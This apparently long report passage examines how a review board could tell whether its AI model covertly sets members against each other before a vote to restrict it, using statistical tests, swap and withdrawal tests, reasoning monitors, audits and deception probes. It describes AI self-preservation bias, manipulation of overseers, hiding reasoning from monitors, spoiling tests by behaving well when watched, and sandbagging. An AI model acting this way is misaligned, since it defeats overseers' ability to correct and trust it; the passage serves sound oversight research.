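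Suppose the version sent to the lawyer makes the officer look worse than the neutral summary does in 30 of the 40 incidents, and better in the other ten. The investigator can use a sign test to calculate how likely a result this lopsided would be if the assistant had no lean, so that each version was as likely to be harsher as milder. The chance of 30 or more harsher versions would then be the chance of at least 30 heads in 40 fair coin tosses, which is 0.11%. An equally strong lean in the officer's favour would have been just as surprising, so the investigator doubles the figure to get a two-sided *p* of about 0.002.

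This calculation treats the incidents as independent, but they may not be. If the assistant's memory of one clash affects its account of the next three, the 40 incidents may provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones. Even eight harsh versions out of ten would give a *p* of 0.11, which is weak evidence. The investigator may also have picked out the worst case. Five members make 20 combinations of a reader and an absent colleague, and the chance that at least one would look this lopsided by luck is about 4%. Repeating the test on new incidents would be a good check. The sign test also ignores the size of the difference, so 30 slightly cool adjectives count as much as 30 serious accusations.

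### Why the result proves a bias and not an intent

If the result holds up, the assistant's messages to the lawyer are biased against the officer. Several things could have caused this:

- The lawyer asks what the officer got wrong, while the other members ask what happened.
- The lawyer has asked for short, blunt briefings, and the officer's qualifications are the first thing to go.
- The lawyer has complained about the officer, and the assistant flatters the lawyer by agreeing.
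- A contractor has secretly instructed the assistant to keep the two apart.
- The assistant is protecting its write access.

Any of these could produce 30 harsh versions out of 40. Examining 400 incidents instead of 40 would give a smaller *p* and make the investigator surer that the bias exists, but it would not help identify the cause.

A leak is another innocent possibility. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes shared accounts and voice assistants that revealed one user's private disclosures to another. The lawyer might have heard the officer's jibe about legal box-ticking through such a leak. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) suggests how to check. In its experiments, one person asks a shared AI agent about someone else who is present, and the researchers check the reply for details that could only have come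 from the other person's profile. An investigator could similarly search the lawyer's briefings for anything the officer had told only the assistant.

### Exchanging names and roles

A swap test repeats the same request with one detail changed. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared a chatbot's replies to the same prompt from users whose names suggested different genders or races. Rickman swapped the gender in 617 care records and compared the summaries that models wrote. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences, but Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. The test can therefore detect a subtle slant in one model and find none in another, though both models date from 2024.

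On the board, the investigator would take a saved request from the lawyer, with all the documents and instructions the assistant had at the time. They would swap the officer's and the engineer's names throughout, so that each appears to have said and done what the other did. They would run the original and swapped versions many times, because replies vary, and then repeat the test with the chair as the reader.

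The table shows what three different causes might look like, using invented hostility scores from 0 to 10.

| Cause | Lawyer reads about officer | Lawyer reads about engineer | Chair reads about officer | Chair reads about engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt style for the lawyer | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| General slant against the officer | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Targeting of the officer in the lawyer's briefings | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

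The blunt style is personalisation, because it depends on who reads the briefing, whoever the briefing describes. Targeting affects one combination of reader and colleague. To separate the two, the investigator takes the gap between the officer's and the engineer's scores in the lawyer's briefings and subtracts the same gap in the chair's briefings. The result is (6 − 2) − (2 − 2) = 4 for targeting and 0 for each of the other causes.

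Flattery can look like targeting. An assistant that echoes its users will also score 4 if the lawyer has been complaining about the officer but not about the engineer. To check for this, the investigator can delete those complaints from the assistant's memory and run the request again. If the hostility remains, flattery probably wasn't the cause. If it disappears, flattery becomes more likely, but an assistant that was deliberately exploiting the lawyer's grievance might also stop once it no longer knew about it.

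Changing what the assistant stands to lose would be more informative. The investigator could rewrite the motion to restrict another company's system and leave everything else the same. If the briefings then become kinder to the officer, the original harshness depended on the assistant's own stake in the motion.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on 23 models. They gave each model the same performance figures, telling it in one case that it was the system in use and might be replaced, and in the other that it was the proposed replacement. Thirteen of the models favoured their own side in both roles in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Models reversed their position most often when the replacement was only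 slightly better. A model would bring up the cost of switching when it was the system in use and dismiss that cost when it was the replacement.

It is less clear whether these models were trying to preserve themselves. A model told "you are the system in use" may argue for that side as an actor or a lawyer would. The contradiction still shows that the role changed the advice. That is useful to know about an assistant that briefs people on whether to restrict it.

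A rerun has to use the same product that the board uses. Klem and Peters put the same quarrels to the same models through their consumer apps and their developer interfaces. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides of a quarrel in 45% of cases in the app, but only 20% through the developer interface. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the opposite pattern, clearing both sides in 43% of cases in the app and 82% through the developer interface. An investigator who used the more convenient developer interface could therefore miss bias in the board's assistant or find bias that it doesn't have.

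Some swaps also make no sense. Rickman left out records that would not describe a comparable situation after the swap, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy. On the board, an argument about contract law may sound so odd coming from the engineer that the assistant reacts to the oddness. A model might also recognise the rerun as a test and behave better.

### Can software recognise manipulative language?

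A simpler idea is to scan every message for manipulative language. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear. The cue closest to turning colleagues against each other, "othering and maligning", was among the three most common. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies when the model had instructions to use them, but in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal.

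More than 90% of the replies from a model with a covert goal contained no cue that the judge could detect. The judge was about 95% accurate on the standard test set and 57% accurate on a set of hard cases. If 8.8% of replies contain a cue, the 95% is only slightly better than the 91% that a detector would score by never flagging anything.

Identifying the specific tactic is even harder. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), a study of manipulation in conversations among several people, reports that no method had an F1 score above 0.16 out of 1 on four tactics that include evasion and feigned innocence. Newer models may do better, but whether a remark is evasive often depends on what the speaker knew, which the text may not show.

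Accurate warnings would be worth having. The best evidence is the October 2026 study by Smith and colleagues, in which live disclosures cut a manipulative chatbot's effect on people's beliefs by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3 on a 100-point scale. After the chatbot's third reply, an interface called DISARM warned users that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged each manipulative reply, and users could click to see the phrase responsible, the tactic and the hidden incentive.

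However, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to plan its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that plan, so DISARM did not detect anything itself. They had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, and they gave up on it. The study is therefore good evidence that people can use accurate warnings, but nobody has shown how to produce such warnings for an assistant that doesn't reveal its plans.

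People given the warnings also questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and went along with it in about 40%. The lawyer might likewise see a tag on a remark about the officer, discount the remark, and never think to ask the officer about it.

Even a reliable detector of manipulative phrases would miss a selective briefing that contained none. Comparing what the AI tells different people at least doesn't require anyone to decide which words are manipulative.

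### What the comparisons would miss

The assistant could describe the officer accurately and politely to the lawyer while leaving out the officer's friendly gestures. A hostility score might not detect this, but a count of the facts it passed on could. Suppose the officer made 12 conciliatory remarks and 12 critical ones over several months, and the assistant passed on two conciliatory remarks and ten critical ones. If it had chosen 12 remarks without regard to their tone, the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be about 0.3%.

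Even this would not be conclusive, because the critical remarks may have been more relevant to the lawyer's work. The count is also reliable only if the investigator knows about all 24 remarks. If the officer made the compromise offer in a private chat with the assistant, no meeting transcript will contain it. The officer may also have asked the assistant to keep the offer confidential.

The log doesn't include conversations held elsewhere. The lawyer and the officer may have fallen out over lunch, or the lawyer may have asked a different chatbot about the officer on a personal phone. The log would then contain the lawyer's sharp questions and the assistant's sharp answers, but not what started them. An investigator who sees only the log might blame the assistant for causing a quarrel when its answers only reflected one.

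If the assistant disparages the officer equally to all four colleagues, comparing the messages they received won't reveal the slant. Only the neutral summary or the transcript would expose it. An assistant that expected its messages to be compared would have a reason to tell everyone the same thing, although this would make it harder to play two members off against each other.

If the model that writes the neutral summary shares the assistant's slant, the two versions will agree and the comparison won't reveal the bias. Using a different developer's model reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, since Khairy and colleagues found some questions about meetings that models from several providers all got wrong. *DIAL-SUMMER* warns that AI judges tend to prefer text written by the same model, so using the assistant's own model as the scorer would be worse.

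Planting known errors can show how much a checker misses. Khairy and colleagues inserted factual errors into correct answers, and their checker caught 92% of them. On a separate set of good and bad answers, it caught 81% of the failures, and 85% of the answers it flagged were failures. The board could likewise add a few deliberately slanted summaries to the ones being checked. If the checker misses half of these, it has probably missed many of the slanted summaries that weren't planted.

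### The logs and direct contact the tests need

| Test | Logs | Contact between people |
|---|---|---|
| Summary audit | A transcript, every version of the summary, and who received which | Speakers confirm what they meant |
| Cross-recipient comparison | Each member's questions and the replies, with times, and everything the assistant could see | Members tell each other what they heard |
| Swap test | The exact request, instructions, documents, memory, settings and model version | Members say which exchanges are realistic |

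The transcript should come from a separate recorder. If the assistant produces both the transcript and the summary, the audit only checks whether they are consistent with each other.

Members' questions matter as much as the AI's replies, because a harsh answer to a harsh question is weak evidence of steering. The model version also matters, because a supplier may update the assistant between the original message and the rerun. If the slant then disappeared, an investigator would not know whether swapping the names or the update had removed it.

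These logs contain the members' candid opinions of one another, so whoever reads them should not be on the board and should report scores and counts, rather than passages from the logs, to the members.

Talking to each other directly would take members less effort than any of the tests. Before a vote, each member could briefly state their own position to the others without going through the assistant, and the others could compare it with what they had been led to expect. The officer would mention the offer to compromise, the lawyer would mention the clause already in draft, and both would ask why they hadn't heard this before. The assistant might have an innocent explanation, but the two could agree on a restriction before anyone had found that explanation.

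## How can steering be told from an ordinary disagreement?

People who work together quarrel over money, status and how much risk to accept, whether or not an AI drafts their messages. Before the review board blames its assistant for a dispute, the board should check how well these ordinary causes explain the dispute. They will usually explain it well, so even a good test for steering would produce mostly false alarms.

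### What colleagues quarrel about

Researchers who study teams distinguish four kinds of conflict. In *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, Yuan, Yin and Sun pooled studies of how each kind relates to team performance. They had about 200 samples of teams for each of the first two kinds in the table. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean that performance always fell at a constant rate as conflict rose.

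| Kind of conflict | What it might look like on the board | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether a configuration file caused the unauthorised changes | −0.09 |
| Relationship | The engineer resents the lawyer's ambush | −0.28 |
| Process | Who has to read the logs, and on whose budget | −0.33 |
| Status | Whether the security officer's judgement outranks the engineer's | −0.38 |

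Conflict may not have caused all of the poor performance, since failing teams may also quarrel more. Still, many teams are both divided and ineffective, so finding a board in that condition is weak evidence that anyone interfered.

Arguments about the work, or task conflict, vary the most in their effects. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the correlation between task conflict and team performance lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80% of settings, so in some settings teams that argue more also do better. The correlation was more negative in samples where task conflict and personal friction were more closely linked. On the board, the engineer felt ambushed by a factual question about whether the log listed two changes or twelve. A dispute can turn personal like this without anyone steering it.

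### Forecasting when a conversation will turn hostile

If software could predict which conversations would turn hostile without steering, an investigator could concentrate on those that turned hostile unexpectedly. Researchers have worked on such forecasts since at least 2018, when *Conversations Gone Awry* studied the opening comments of discussions between Wikipedia editors. Discussions that later turned hostile were more likely to begin with direct questions or sentences starting with "you".

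Those signs would mislead an investigator if the AI had written the opening. Suppose the engineer asks the assistant to find out politely who edited a file, and the assistant drafts, "You edited this file. Why?" An investigator relying on the text would correctly predict trouble but attribute it to the engineer.

The forecasts are also not very accurate. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on discussions from the Reddit forum r/changemyview, half of which ended with a moderator removing a rude or hostile comment. The best model was right 71% of the time. It flagged 76% of the discussions that turned hostile, but also 34% of those that stayed civil. All 13 models are small by current standards, so newer ones may do better.

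People raise fewer false alarms than models do. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) showed discussions to nine volunteers one comment at a time and asked them to raise an alarm before any personal attack. In the second round, the volunteers wrongly flagged 16% of the civil discussions, compared with 36% for the best model on the same sample. They also missed almost half of the hostile ones. The volunteers seemed to hold back when they expected a tense moment to pass.

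Kim and colleagues then had the model delay its alarms in a similar way. Whenever it was about to raise one, another model wrote ten possible next replies, and the system waited if at least eight seemed to calm the discussion. False alarms fell from 34% to 27%, but the share of hostile discussions it caught also fell, from 76% to 68%.

These figures come from data in which half of the discussions turned hostile. If only 15% of the board's threads turned hostile, about 31% of the improved system's alarms would be correct. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) also used only Wikipedia and Reddit discussions, and leaves meetings and in-person conversations to future work. A system trained on rude comments would also miss a colleague who shows hostility by taking three days to answer.

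### Why most positive results would be wrong

Correctly predicting that a dispute will turn hostile would not show that an AI steered it, and steering is presumably much rarer than hostility. The weight a positive test result deserves depends on the base rate, which is the share of all disputes that involve steering.

Suppose an AI steers 1 in 1,000 disputes, and a test flags 90% of steered disputes and 5% of ordinary ones. Among 100,000 disputes, 100 are steered, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary disputes. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged disputes are steered, so a flagged dispute has a 1.8% chance of being steered.

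If a second test of the same quality were independent of the first, it would flag 81 of the 90 steered disputes and about 250 of the 4,995 ordinary ones. A dispute flagged by both tests would have about a 25% chance of being steered. The table shows how much these results depend on the base rate.

| Steered disputes | Chance of steering after one positive test | After two independent positive tests |
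|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% | 76.6% |
| 1 in 20 | 48.6% | 94.5% |

Nobody has measured what share of real disputes an AI is covertly steering. The share is probably higher for disputes that break out just before a vote to restrict the AI than for disputes about holiday dates, and higher still if someone has found a secret instruction to divide the team. An investigator should therefore test the disputes where steering is more likely, because scanning every quarrel in the company would mainly produce false alarms.

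The second test helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it also wrongly flags half of the ordinary disputes that the first test wrongly flagged, two positive results would mean only a 3.1% chance of steering, instead of 24.5%.

Such overlap is hard to avoid. If the lawyer asks hostile questions about the officer, the answers could fail a comparison of messages and also set off a detector of hostile language. Using the same AI judge or the same incomplete log for both tests would also tend to produce shared mistakes.

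Tests that use different evidence can still produce the same false positive. A flattering assistant with no hidden aim would tell each member something different, and removing it might calm the quarrel, so both a comparison of messages and a withdrawal test could wrongly indicate steering. A record showing who gave the assistant a secret instruction would be much more independent evidence, because flattery does not create such records.

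### Taking the AI out of some conversations

The withdrawal test removes the AI from some randomly chosen exchanges to see whether conflict falls. For the board's written messages, it could work like this:

1. Before each new thread, a random draw decides whether the assistant drafts the messages or the members write to each other without it.
2. Raters who don't know the result of the draw decide whether each finished thread was hostile.
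3. The investigator compares the share of hostile threads in the two groups, and keeps each thread in the group it was drawn for even if a member broke the rule.

The random draw is necessary because people may ask for help with their most awkward messages. Threads with AI drafts would then be more hostile even if the drafts were excellent. The third step prevents the same problem when members secretly use the assistant for a difficult thread.

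Suppose that 15% of threads turn hostile with AI drafting and 10% without it. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of threads needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The test therefore needs about 1,360 threads in total.

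This assumes that the threads are independent, but an insult in one thread can affect how people treat each other in the next. To limit this spillover, the investigator could assign whole blocks of threads between the same people to one condition. If each block contains 20 threads and the correlation between threads in a block is 0.05, the required number of threads grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 1,330 in each group.

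A board that starts 20 threads a week would need 68 weeks to collect even the original 1,360, and its vote is next week. After five weeks it would have 50 threads in each group, and roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if removing the AI eliminated hostile threads. Rating hostility on a scale would give more information than a yes or no, but with 50 threads per group the board could still reliably detect only a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations or more.

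A company with thousands of employees could finish the test quickly by combining results from all its teams, and could learn whether the assistant has even a modest effect on employees in general. But if the assistant were steering only the five-person review board, the company-wide average would barely change. The board could test its own members separately and detect a very large effect, but a modest one would be hard to detect with so few people.

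The board could still stop using the assistant for messages about the vote. This would take little effort and would not require proof that the assistant did anything wrong.

If hostility falls when members write their own messages, the assistant may have been steering them, flattering them or merely drafting brusquely. Hostility could also persist even if the assistant was responsible, because members may still be responding to real slights that it helped cause earlier. The assistant may also still be advising members privately and summarising their meetings. A stricter test would withdraw drafting, advice and summaries together for a few weeks at a time.

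An assistant that noticed the test could spoil it by writing gentler drafts until the test ended. The two groups would then look alike, and the assistant would appear harmless. Hostility might be lower in both groups than in earlier months, but that could also happen because members who know about the test behave better. The assistant could even use its private advice to inflame the threads it wasn't drafting for, so that removing it seemed to increase hostility.

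The company could reduce this problem by removing the assistant from a random tenth of threads every week, with no announced start or end. The assistant could then pass only by behaving well all the time. However, the smaller group of threads without the assistant would take longer to reach a useful size.

### Can people spot a manipulator in their own group?

In *Sword and Shield*, Lim, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this with an online game based on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. Twenty-five people played in groups of five, each with one secret manipulator, one moderator known to everyone, and three ordinary users. They discussed contentious issues such as euthanasia and foreign workers, and every player had a private AI chatbot. The manipulator had to push the group towards a particular opinion and post at least one piece of false content each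 round.

After each of four rounds, the players voted on who the manipulator was. The real manipulator was the sole top suspect in five of the 20 rounds and tied for top suspect in one more. Picking at random from the four players other than the moderator would also have been right in five rounds on average.

The result is less damning than it looks, because one group agreed to take turns voting for different players to ensure it won at least one prize. Three of the five successes came from another group, whose manipulator drew suspicion early with a crude remark about foreigners. Five manipulators are too few to establish a reliable detection rate, but the study's examples show how groups go wrong.

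In one group, an innocent user who opposed compulsory military service for women was the top suspect for three rounds and eventually announced that they would keep quiet. Another group suspected a user whose posts were emotional. In the last round, that user was the only one to object when the manipulator falsely claimed that education is not correlated with earnings. The others ignored the objection and voted for the user again.

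Lim and colleagues also saw players quickly join in once someone had made an accusation. So if four members of the review board suspect the assistant of favouring the engineer, three of them may only be agreeing with the first. Members could write down their suspicions and reasons separately before discussing them, which would at least show whether they had noticed the same thing independently.

The players had an important advantage over the board because they knew that their group contained a manipulator. The manipulators also had to post something false, whereas an assistant can divide people using only true facts. But the players had only a few hours together, and colleagues who have worked together for years may notice when a message doesn't sound like its supposed author. The manipulators were also people using AI to promote an opinion, so the study did not test whether a group can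 recognise an AI that is setting its members against each other.

### What looking for steering costs

A company that ran the 90% test on 1,000 disputes a year would wrongly flag about 50 and catch roughly one steered dispute. Each false alarm could leave at least two people wondering whether a colleague had been manipulated, or had used the assistant against them. Such suspicion can lead a group to expel a loyal member, as the Communist Party did with William Albertson.

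A search for steering can also give people an excuse to ignore honest dissent. If the security officer calls for a restriction, the engineer might reply that the assistant gave the officer the idea. Even if that were true, the officer could be right, because the log would still list twelve unauthorised changes. The board should therefore judge the proposed restriction by the log and investigate the assistant separately. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to protect the system could discredit its critics by claiming they had been manipulated.

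Automatic warnings carry a similar risk. Kim and colleagues caution that intervening in a conversation that seems about to turn hostile may disrupt legitimate disagreement or suppress minority views. If a warning appeared whenever the security officer pressed a point, the officer might stop pressing it, much as the innocent player in the disinformation game went quiet.

The tests also require someone to read or score employees' messages. Members who know this may become more guarded or move their conversations to private phones, leaving the investigator with a less complete record. For the withdrawal test, the board could reduce the intrusion by asking members to rate their own threads instead of having others read them. But members would know whether they had the assistant's help, which could influence their ratings.

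### What European rules allow

In the European Union, anyone who scores staff messages must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as well as the AI Act. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains that a use of AI the Act doesn't prohibit can still be unlawful, for example because there is no legal basis for processing the personal data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the GDPR also requires fairness, which rules out processing that is unexpected or misleading to the people concerned. Secretly scanning the board's messages for signs of manipulation would be hard to reconcile with the fairness requirement.

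The AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text. Software could therefore score the lawyer's emails for anger without breaching this ban, but scoring the lawyer's voice in a recorded meeting would probably breach it. The ban's safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so the company could not rely on it merely by calling its investigation AI safety work. It is unclear whether the ban applies to a transcription tool that infers emotions as a secondary function.

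Data protection authorities were restricting such analysis before the ban. In the 2022 Budapest Bank case, the Hungarian authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. It stressed that employees' interests had to be weighed separately against the bank's because of their subordinate position.

The EU AI Act classes AI tools for managing workers as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. A detector that scored individual members' conduct might fall into this category, depending on how the company used it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed most of the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

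The Act's ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2025 and could cover the assistant. The European Commission says the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. Its examples of deceptive techniques include a system that recognises when it is under evaluation, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. Accuracy may not be a defence either, because the Commission's guidelines draw on consumer law, under which accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts someone's decision. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

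But the ban applies only if the manipulation substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A ruined friendship or a postponed vote might not count as significant harm. The case would be stronger if the divided board left the system unrestricted and the system then seriously harmed someone, because the ban also covers harm to people outside the manipulated group. A regulator would still need to show a plausible causal link between the assistant's messages and the board's decision, so it would face much the same problem of ruling out an ordinary disagreement.

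Being fair to employees can also make it harder to keep a test secret from the AI. The company should tell board members about a withdrawal test and explain who will see their messages. If it emails them and the assistant summarises their email, the assistant will learn about the test. The chair could instead explain it in person, in a meeting that the assistant doesn't record or summarise.

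## Can the model's reasoning or internal workings reveal the intent?

A model's written reasoning and internal activity can sometimes reveal why it slanted its messages, but neither can yet show that a model had no hidden aim.

If the review board establishes that the assistant's briefings to the lawyer are biased against the security officer, its next step should depend on the cause of the bias.

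| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The slant follows the lawyer's own complaints | Retrain the model against sycophancy |
| A developer's instruction | Text in the product's standing instructions | Change the text and question whoever wrote it |
| An outsider's tampering | An instruction, login or altered file that nobody can account for | Cut off the intruder and restore a clean version |
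| A goal of the model's own | No such instruction, and a slant that depends on what the model stands to lose | Restrict the system while its supplier investigates the training |

Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning could make its intent harder to detect. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) describes a model that cheated on programming tasks and wrote about doing so in its reasoning. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Similarly, if a supplier mistook a model with its own goal for a flatterer and trained it to stop writing sentences that revealed the goal, the model could keep the goal while the evidence disappeared.

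### Reading the written reasoning

The usual way to monitor an AI agent is to have another advanced model review its actions and chain of thought, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. On the board, this monitor would receive the lawyer's question, the documents the assistant could see, the assistant's reasoning and the finished briefing. It would score how suspicious each exchange looked, and a person would read the exchanges that scored above some threshold. A company can run the monitor before each message goes out, or offline, on the records afterwards.

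Models sometimes write things in their reasoning that they hide from users. In one set of tests, AISI gave models a work history in which they had already reasoned about sabotaging a task. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning and its outward account of the work disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A monitor with access only to the outward account would have had much less evidence.

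*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. In the paper's tests, scores tended to rise as the reasoning got longer. This is discouraging for the board because an assistant may write little or no reasoning before it shortens an email.

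A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and using a hint on a test question is very different from planning to divide two colleagues.

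Still, the lower figure gives a sense of what a monitor could expect. If the assistant revealed its motive in 25% of briefings, independently each time, the chance that it would never reveal it in 30 briefings is about 0.02%. If it omitted a compromise offer from just one briefing, the chance that it would not reveal its motive there is 75%. A long campaign would therefore be easier to catch than one well-timed omission, unless the assistant had learned to avoid mentioning its motive.

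In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could degrade. By December AISI had measurements, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. The article also reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. They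 were also more likely than earlier models to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and the study doesn't show how often models withhold reasoning without being told to.

The first result may matter less to the board than it seems. Deciding to leave one friendly remark out of a briefing takes far less thought than a six-minute maths problem, so older models could presumably have done it without writing anything down. Keeping two people apart for months, and adjusting whenever they begin to reconcile, would take more planning. It may also require notes the assistant can return to later, which an investigator could read.

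### When the reasoning is an excuse

A monitor can read everything a model wrote and still clear it because the model has given itself a reason that seems acceptable, such as Mythos 5's claim that its human target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in Anthropic's testing in which Mythos 5 also acted against its developer's wishes. Anthropic's offline monitor would probably not have flagged this conduct, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made it seem justified.

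In AISI's replays of the July 2026 incident, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm, depending on the model. A monitor searching the other runs for signs that the model knew it was doing wrong would have found none.

The assistant's excuses on the board would sound duller. Each time it dropped one of the officer's conciliatory remarks, it might write that the lawyer prefers short briefings, which is a reasonable explanation for any one omission. The monitor would have to look at many omissions together and check whether the assistant also cut the officer's jibes. If it only ever cut the friendly remarks, the lawyer's preference couldn't fully explain the omissions. It would still be unclear whether the model was hiding a plan or had reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues face the same uncertainty, since they had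 to rely on text from the model under investigation. They add that they could not have understood the incident at all without that text.

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that recent incidents of AI misbehavior left a lot of evidence in reasoning and logs, and that current models still seem fairly bad at concealment. Rein links to an OpenAI case in which the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Rein wants companies to treat the software that records and displays an AI's conduct as security-critical, so that the AI can't tamper with it.

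### Searching for a hidden objective

Reading transcripts works best when somebody already suspects a particular exchange. In an alignment audit, investigators start from the model and try to determine its objectives. If they find nothing, it is hard to know whether there was nothing to find, so researchers test their methods on models in which they have planted an objective.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude to please reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training, even where the scoring was flawed. They invented the flaws, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate, and taught them to the model through made-up documents. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective.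 The fourth team didn't find it and could only converse with the model through the developer interface.

One failure doesn't prove that access made the difference, but it is a bad sign for the review board, whose position is closest to the fourth team's. The successful teams could also search training data that contained documents about the flaws the model exploited, which could lead them straight to the answer. In a real case, a goal that emerged by accident might have no such documents behind it.

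Later work has used AI agents to do the searching. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a single agent identified the same model's objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. At 13%, ten independent attempts would have a 75% chance of including at least one correct answer, but an auditor would still have to work out which reports to believe.

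*AuditBench* (2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret loyalties, the case closest to the contractor's assistant. The difficulty of finding a behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it, and models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. Tools that worked well alone often failed to help the AI agent meant to use them. A high success rate on one planted objective is therefore weak evidence that auditors will find another.

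In December 2025 AISI published a game of this kind that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The auditors couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones.

None of these games used a model trained to covertly steer conflict among its overseers. Researchers could train one assistant to keep two reviewers divided and another only to flatter them, make the two assistants' briefings equally slanted, and ask auditors to identify which assistant is which. The board would learn more from the auditors' error rate than from any result above.

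### Measuring deception inside the model

An internal measurement doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A deception probe is a small statistical model that looks for a pattern in these numbers. Training one takes four steps:

1. Have the model answer similar questions under instructions to be honest and under instructions to deceive.
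2. Record its activations at a chosen layer while it produces each answer.
3. Find the weights that best separate the two groups of activations.
4. Run the probe on ordinary conversations and set the alarm threshold so that it rarely goes off.

The simplest version of the probe calculates 1/(1 + e^−(w·a + b)), where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means the activations look more like those from the deceptive answers.

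In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes of this kind on Meta's Llama 3.3 and tested them on situations that weren't in the training data, such as a simulated trader concealing insider trading. Their best probe ranked a random deceptive reply above a random honest one between 96% and 99.9% of the time. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95–99% of deceptive replies.

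Even with such strong results, most of the probe's alarms would be false because deception is rare. If the assistant writes 10,000 messages a month and ten are deceptive, the probe would flag nine or ten of those along with about 100 honest messages, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. The researchers considered the probe's performance too weak for a robust defence.

Probes and other lie detectors also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. *Liars' Bench* (2025) collected 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models and tested three detection techniques on them. The techniques consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially when a reader couldn't tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied, which is when an investigator most needs a probe.

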